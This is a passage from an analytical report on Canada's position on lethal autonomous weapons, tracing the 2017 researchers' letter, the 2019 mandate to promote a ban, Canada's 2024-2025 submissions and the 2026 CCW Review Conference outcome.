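Autonomous weapons also came up in Canada when Liberal senators held an open meeting about AI and robotics. NanaimoNewsNOW's *Don't forget the 'killer robots,' feds told amid artificial intelligence push* reported that the experts there saw benefits in the technology, but some wanted a well-defined national plan for it.

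Kennedy Stewart, a New Democratic Party (NDP) member of parliament from British Columbia, made the most direct attempt to get an answer. In a written question printed in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #306*, Stewart asked when the prime minister would respond to the letter of 2 November. Stewart noted that Canada's policy on these weapons consisted of a single sentence in *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, and asked whether the government was working on a fuller policy and when it would consult Parliament. Stewart also went beyond the letter, asking what the government was doing to stop others from using Canadian AI to develop autonomous weapons, in Canada or abroad.

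The government tabled its answer in June 2018. Hansard records only the tabling, because ministers answer questions of this type by depositing a document instead of speaking in the House. There is no known reply from Trudeau to the five authors, so that document may be the closest the government came to answering them. The exchange shows that the government knew about the letter and had to consider what to say about it.

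By January 2019 little had changed. In OpenCanada's *Why 'killer robots' are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019), a writer from Mines Action Canada said the government stood "nowhere special" on autonomous weapons. The article wrongly described the researchers' letter as a request for national legislation, which the writer did want, along with leadership abroad. The writer argued that weapons with biased software would endanger people the software misidentifies, especially dark-skinned women, and that this should trouble a government with a feminist foreign policy. In Geneva, Canada's own remarks on gender had been partly about who sat on the panels.

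The article also reported a poll that the campaign had commissioned from Ipsos. In December 2018, 60 per cent of Canadian respondents opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, up from 55 per cent in January 2017. Another 15 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Opposition across all the countries in the poll rose by the same five points, from 56 to 61 per cent, so the Canadian increase is little evidence that the letter changed opinion. Of the Canadians who objected, 67 per cent gave as one reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is close to the moral line drawn in the letter.

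The Library of Parliament (2019) noted that the government still had no official definition of an autonomous weapon system. The defence department defined autonomous systems in general by their ability to choose among courses of action, a definition that could include a driverless supply truck.

Kerr died in August 2019, before the government changed its position.

### The mandate letter of December 2019

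Canada's diplomats were still stating the government's earlier position in mid-November 2019. In the Government of Canada's *General exchange of views* (2019), a statement to the annual meeting of the CCW's members, they said that legal debate about autonomous weapons "should centre on compliance with International Humanitarian Law". They welcomed guiding principles that the GGE had agreed on and supported two more years of talks, but did not call for a ban or a treaty.

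Four weeks later Trudeau gave his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, quite different instructions. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (2019), dated 13 December, he told Champagne to "advance international efforts to ban" the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. Global News shortened this to a request to "ban" the weapons, which makes it sound more decisive than it was. Champagne could follow the instruction by advancing those efforts only a little, and Trudeau set no date and did not mention a treaty.

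The instruction was still a real change. The Ploughshares Monitor's *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020) noted that foreign ministers' mandate letters had barely mentioned disarmament for many years, and that Canada had previously thought existing law sufficient. Mines Action Canada said Canada had been "waffling" for years and now had to work actively for a ban, as Austria, Brazil and Chile did. It thought states could achieve a ban in two to three years with enough political will.

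In *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, Project Ploughshares was also pleased, but expected resistance from the defence department, which might not want to rule out new technology. It stressed that the proposed ban was narrow, covering only fully autonomous weapons, which work without any human control. Kerr and his co-authors had objected to weapons without *meaningful* human control. A government could oppose fully autonomous weapons and still accept one whose operator approves a computer's targets every few seconds.

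On 12 February 2020, civil servants briefed Champagne on the instruction in an information memorandum, Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020), whose full title repeats the instruction word for word. Nine days later, Champagne set out Canada's foreign policy priorities in Montreal and did not mention autonomous weapons or disarmament. The Ploughshares Monitor did not interpret this as a decision to drop the subject.

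By March 2020 campaigners counted 30 states that had called for a ban, and Canada was still not one of them. The mandate letter had called for promoting a ban three months earlier, but in the main forum for the issue, the government had not told other states that it wanted one.

Canada said nothing during the week of virtual sessions that the CCW held in September 2020, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. The pandemic had disrupted diplomacy everywhere, but it does not fully explain Canada's silence, since Germany took a leading role that year under the same conditions. On the evidence of 2020, Champagne's instruction had changed Canada's stated aim but not its conduct.

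### Whether the letter influenced the mandate

The letter may have influenced the government. Five prominent scholars asked Trudeau to support a ban and help negotiate it, and two years later he told a minister to promote one. Three of the scholars were central to an AI strategy that the government was proud of. Officials knew about the letter, at least from Stewart's question, and campaigners kept reminding them of it.

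However, the Liberals' support for a ban came two years after the letter, and many others also wanted one. Mines Action Canada and Project Ploughshares had been lobbying throughout. Mines Action Canada's *2016* (2016) quotes a Liberal promise from before the 2015 election to work with "experts and civil society" on "appropriate policies" to address the use and spread of autonomous weapons. That promise did not mention a ban, so something must have moved the party to support one by 2019. The letter could have helped, but so could the campaigners, or officials who watched the list of supporting states grow.

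Party competition is another possible explanation. Vote Mate's *Autonomous weapons platforms* (2019), part of a guide to that year's election, found no policy on the subject from the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois, the People's Party or even Stewart's NDP. But it also quotes a platform, apparently the Greens', that promised to ban autonomous weapons and fight for a global pact against them. So the idea was circulating during the campaign, a couple of months before Trudeau signed the mandate letter.

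The wording of the mandate suggests, though only weakly, that whoever drafted it had the language of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in mind rather than the 2017 letter. The researchers wrote about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "weaponizing AI", and never used the phrase "fully autonomous". The campaign used it constantly. Its standard demand was a ban on the "development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons", and Trudeau's instruction is nearly the same but leaves out production. The evidence is thin because the phrase was common by 2019 and an official could have picked it up anywhere.

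Australia is a roughly comparable case. Its government received almost the same letter on the same day, from a similar group of people, but moved in the opposite direction. By 2019 it rejected the phrase "human control" and preferred "System of Control", which covers a weapon from its design to its use. Project Ploughshares adds that the Australian government was spending close to five million Australian dollars on research into designing ethical killing machines. A letter like this was plainly not enough to change a government's policy, but it might still have mattered to one already inclined to listen, and Trudeau's Liberals had at least promised to consult experts.

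The campaigners' accounts are perhaps the most telling, because they had every reason to celebrate the letter if they thought it had worked. Mines Action Canada did not mention the letter when it welcomed the mandate. Project Ploughshares did, but only to say that its signatories were now well placed to help the government. Another Project Ploughshares article, *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy*, named the international campaign and thousands of technology workers as already calling for a ban.

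No known government document names the letter as a reason for the mandate. The public record of the February 2020 memorandum gives only its title, and the full text could change this assessment, as could the answer to Stewart's question. On the current evidence, any influence was most likely indirect. The letter gave campaigners a list of respected Canadian scientists to cite, and they cited it to diplomats in 2018 and to the public in 2019. That probably made it easier for a government with an AI strategy to support a ban, though nobody has shown that it was decisive.

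## Canada's policy and the UN talks from 2021 to November 2026

### The end of the ban instruction

Trudeau's instruction to promote a ban on fully autonomous weapons lasted two years. In January 2021 he sent Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, the *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (Office of the Prime Minister, 2021). He did not mention the weapons in it, but he told Garneau that it did not replace earlier commitments, so the 2019 instruction still applied. That December, the Office of the Prime Minister (2021) published a new letter for the next foreign minister, Mélanie Joly. Trudeau gave Joly about twenty tasks, including a NATO centre on climate and security and a UNESCO convention on online culture. He did not include autonomous weapons or carry over the older commitments.

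The Ploughshares Monitor's *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) treated this as a small loss, because the government had never carried out the instruction. It expressed more concern about a choice Canada made in March 2022. Twenty-three countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, had proposed limits on certain weapons. Canada instead joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing "principles and good practices", which appeared to be voluntary. The article attributed that choice partly to the American preference for a flexible code of conduct and partly to the defence department, which was perhaps keener than the foreign ministry to keep its options open. This is a campaigner's plausible guess about what happened inside the government.

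Canada supported three broader initiatives, none of which obliged it to do anything. It was one of the 70 states behind the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, delivered at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. In 2023 it signed an American-led declaration on military AI and supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly adopted that December.

### Canada's 2024 submission

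The resolution asked governments for their views, and Canada replied in 2024 with *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The paper says that Canada opposes fully autonomous weapons. It also says that a treaty is one option, but that it is "unclear at this stage" what gaps in existing law a treaty would fill.

These two positions are consistent because of how the officials defined their terms. They held that IHL already requires every weapon to keep "a degree of human involvement", with people remaining accountable for what it does. They described fully autonomous weapons as those that lack appropriate human involvement and therefore do not comply with IHL. Under this definition, fully autonomous weapons are already illegal, so Canada can oppose all of them without giving anything up, and a treaty banning them looks redundant.

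The effect of this position depends on how much human involvement is appropriate, which the officials did not specify. They said that "involvement" covers both human judgment and human control, and that states should seek consensus on where to draw the line.

Suppose Canadian troops expect an armoured column to cross a valley. An officer checks that the villagers have left, marks a ten-kilometre square on a map, and launches twenty loitering munitions to spend an hour searching it for targets. Engineers have trained their software to recognise tanks, and military lawyers have approved it. One munition finds a large tracked vehicle and destroys it before anyone has looked at it.

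The officer used judgment in choosing the place, time and type of target, and may have been able to call the munitions back. A government could reasonably describe that as appropriate human involvement. But on any natural reading, the test in the 2017 letter forbids the weapon, because it requires people to decide whether a target is legitimate, and nobody decided that about this vehicle, which might have been a tank or a farmer's bulldozer.

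Canada might also reject it, though its submission supports either answer. Its officials objected that fully autonomous weapons remove people from "part of the life cycle", which makes responsibility hard to trace. Picking the target is surely part of that cycle. But they also wrote that commanders answer for all force used under their command, "be it by a human subordinate or a machine". In the valley, responsibility is easy to trace because everyone knows who drew the square.

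Canada called bias in a weapon's software a primary concern and wanted the General Assembly's resolution to go further on it. It also wanted states to study how predictable these weapons are, and it offered four principles that it could support as a consensus. Two restate the requirements of international humanitarian law and human involvement. Under the other two, states would update their military policies and voluntarily exchange information about legal reviews.

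The following year, Canada moved slightly closer to the letter's language. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), delivered in New York in October, only welcomed the GGE's progress and repeated that all weapons must comply with IHL. A month later, the Government of Canada (2025) submitted a working paper to the CCW. It had planned to deliver the paper as a speech, but the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as Reaching Critical Will recorded.

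In that paper Canada called for "meaningful human control where it is required to uphold" the IHL principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Kerr also used the phrase "meaningful human control", but he wanted such control whether or not a machine could obey the law without it. Canada's wording makes control a means of obeying the law, so human control might no longer be required if a weapon could one day reliably tell civilians from soldiers on its own.

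### Whether existing law is enough

The legal scholar Craig Martin calls Canada's approach "studied ambiguity". He writes in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a July 2026 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, that Canada has spoken in favour of a ban on fully autonomous weapons and taken a real part in the Geneva talks. But he says it has avoided supporting negotiations on binding rules and has not enacted meaningful limits on military AI at home.

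Martin finds the ambiguity understandable but thinks Canada should now give it up. The GGE's mandate was about to expire, most CCW members wanted to negotiate, and armies had arguably already used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Martin also argues that the draft under discussion matched what Canada said it wanted, including meaningful human control. This overstates the match a little, since Canada did not use that phrase in its 2024 submission and attached a condition to it in 2025. But if Canada really is undecided about what "appropriate" means, it has a good reason to take part in the negotiations where other states will settle the meaning.

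This stems from a disagreement about whether international humanitarian law can already deal with autonomous weapons. Leah West, a professor at Carleton University and a former Canadian Forces officer, thinks the law is adequate for holding people responsible. West told Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, that whoever gives an AI system the freedom to attack is responsible for the result, just as they would be if they approved a strike on flimsy information, and that not knowing how the system works is no excuse. West, who had worked in targeting, recalled that an officer's initials go next to the order to strike.

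Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

Supporters of a treaty fear leaving it to each state. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. In the valley example, one country's lawyers could approve the munitions and another's could reject them, with both applying the principle of distinction in good faith. Martin adds a stronger claim, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a growing number of legal scholars support, that weapons with little or no human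 supervision cannot comply with IHL in all circumstances and so need their own rules.

Canada's submission contains a good deal of evidence for the Austrian view. Its officials could not see what gap a treaty would fill, but a few lines later they asked states to agree on what human involvement the law requires, and noted that states seem to differ over predictability. These are gaps, but arguably gaps in interpretation that governments could close without a treaty, by comparing their legal reviews. That would be quicker, and easier to revise as the technology changes, but it would depend on armies being candid about their newest weapons, and the exchange Canada proposed was voluntary.

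Singapore raised a more practical doubt in September. It shared the hope for binding rules, but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. This argument is better than the one Canada made, although the landmine treaty is a partial answer to it.

Existing law also works only if armies obey it. West generally trusted American commanders to do so, but conceded that a second strike on an alleged drug-smuggling boat, which killed the survivors of the first, was a blatant violation. That violation weakens the case for relying on existing law, but it does not strengthen the case for a treaty, since a state that ignores one of the oldest rules of war could presumably ignore a new one. The best reason for a treaty is therefore the uncertainty among states that do mean to comply, including Canada.

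### Canadian policy at home

According to Canada's defence AI strategy, as Reevely quotes it, "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". A human in the loop usually means a person who has to approve an attack before it happens, which would rule out the munitions in the valley. The government has therefore accepted for its own forces something close to the standard that it has not asked other states to accept in a treaty. However, the Canadian rule is only a policy, and Kerr criticised the American one for the same reason.

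The word "always" may be hard to keep to. West saw little harm in letting drones in Ukraine switch to an automatic mode as they close in, since only military targets are in range, and asked whether a human in the loop matters there. The CDA Institute (2026), a Canadian defence think tank, reported that participants in its discussions of autonomous systems disagreed about, among other things, how far machines should make lethal decisions without people. One worry was that waiting for human input could be dangerous when intercontinental missiles are on their way.

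A rule that a person must approve each strike can also be too weak. Policy Options describes how Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target from an AI system called Lavender, although they knew that it misidentified people in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Some called themselves rubber stampers. The magazine proposes that Canada require enough time and information for a person to stop an attack, and refuse to deploy a system if its supplier will not hand over event logs when something goes wrong. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares made a similar point about volume, telling Reevely that the Israeli military had gone from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day.

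The Canadian government has not published rules this specific. Project Ploughshares complained in *More clarity on Canada's views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* that the military had spoken of a red line without explaining where it was or whether all commanders understood it the same way. According to Mines Action Canada, the national AI strategy of June 2026 barely mentions defence or weapons.

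In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Policy Options calculated that this could take Canada's defence budget above $100 billion a year, more than double its level then. Much of the new equipment will probably contain AI, and the military will have to decide what it will accept before it signs the contracts.

Cohere, the Toronto company that the government treats as its AI champion, is seeking some of this business. In 2025 it agreed with the government to look for uses of its systems in public services, and it has a deal with Thales, a defence company, to provide AI for the Canadian Armed Forces. Reevely asked whether Cohere would insist on contracts that ban the use of its tools in autonomous weapons. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but wrote that the company works with allied governments that have their own legal and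 oversight systems. Cohere thus leaves it to its customers to restrict this use, which is reasonable only if they have done so.

The American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in fully autonomous weapons because it considered the technology too unreliable to power them. On the eve of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. His response is unlikely to have encouraged other companies to set similar limits. Hiebert recalls in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" the previous September.

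Reevely concludes that Canada's position will be harder to hold while its main ally and its potential adversaries are both pursuing these weapons. Nobody has shown that Washington has asked Canada to stop keeping a human in the loop. The pressure comes from having to fight alongside American forces, and share the defence of North America with them, when American weapons may attack without human approval. Canada's caution about a treaty made more sense in 2022 and 2023, when staying close to the United States meant signing up to American proposals for restraint.

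### The rolling text

The talks in Geneva had meanwhile produced a draft. In 2023 the CCW's members told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that did not to work on the same document. Global Affairs Canada welcomed this three-year mandate at the General Assembly in 2024. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a rolling text that year and revised it from session to session. Its two tiers would prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest.

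Support for negotiations based on the text grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states in favour at the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026 and four more in September, for a total of 76. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. Canada had not joined the group by July, when Martin was urging it to, so it was still outside in September unless it was one of the four states added that month. Automated Decision Research does list Canada among the 21 countries that spoke between five and nine times in the March session, a clear change from 2022, when the Ploughshares Monitor criticized its persistent silence.

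In late August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for international rules. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning that machines would target humans, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Their wording closely resembles that of the 2017 letter, but they did not call for a blanket ban. The ICRC wanted the CCW's Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

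The GGE adopted its final report by consensus at the end of its session in early September. For the first time, all the members had agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapons system. They also agreed that complying with IHL requires "control and human judgment", and they endorsed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Canada had used the same two concepts, control and judgment, to explain "involvement" in 2024. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". The officer who drew a square on a map could claim to have done so indirectly, so the text may not settle the valley case any better than Canada's own phrase does.

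Reaching consensus required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the final version had weaker prohibitions and had lost the references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every earlier draft. Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on preventing bias. The agreed text was therefore weakest on some of the subjects that Canada had most wanted states to address, including predictability and bias.

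### The Review Conference

By September the members were mostly arguing about the next mandate. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand wanted the GGE to negotiate an instrument, and Austria warned that more deliberation would solve nothing. The United States said the group needed several more years and more sessions to work through legal and technical details. India also preferred to continue deliberating. Panama suggested that if the members only wanted to repeat the last ten years of discussion, they should limit it to five days.

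The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, but Canada had not. Belgium is also in NATO, which suggests that NATO membership was not what kept Canada from joining the proposal. BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) reported that the conference was running out of time by that Friday, when it was due to end, mainly because Russia had slowed the talks.

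On Saturday 21 November, the members agreed to extend the talks by two years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

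The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the group can now work on an accord instead of a list of elements for one. But a state that wants only a political declaration lost nothing by agreeing to the mandate, and any member can still block the result. The compromise also suited Canada's 2024 position, since it kept a treaty possible without requiring any state to say whether one was needed.

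### Bengio and Hinton since 2024

Of the four surviving authors, Bengio and Hinton have been the most prominent in public debate about AI's dangers, and weapons are now a smaller part of their warnings. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, Hinton included lethal weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill among the short-term risks that needed urgent attention from governments.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. The statement was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had also hosted the company founders' letter of 2017. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes Bengio's view that safe progress depends on learning to build AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people",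 whether because its own goals go wrong or because someone misuses it. This principle would seem to exclude autonomous weapons, since a weapon is meant to harm people, though Bengio was not writing about them.

The prohibition they asked for in 2025 would end once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. But progress in engineering would not have lifted the ban they asked for in the 2017 letter to Trudeau, because their reason for it was that machines should not decide who dies.
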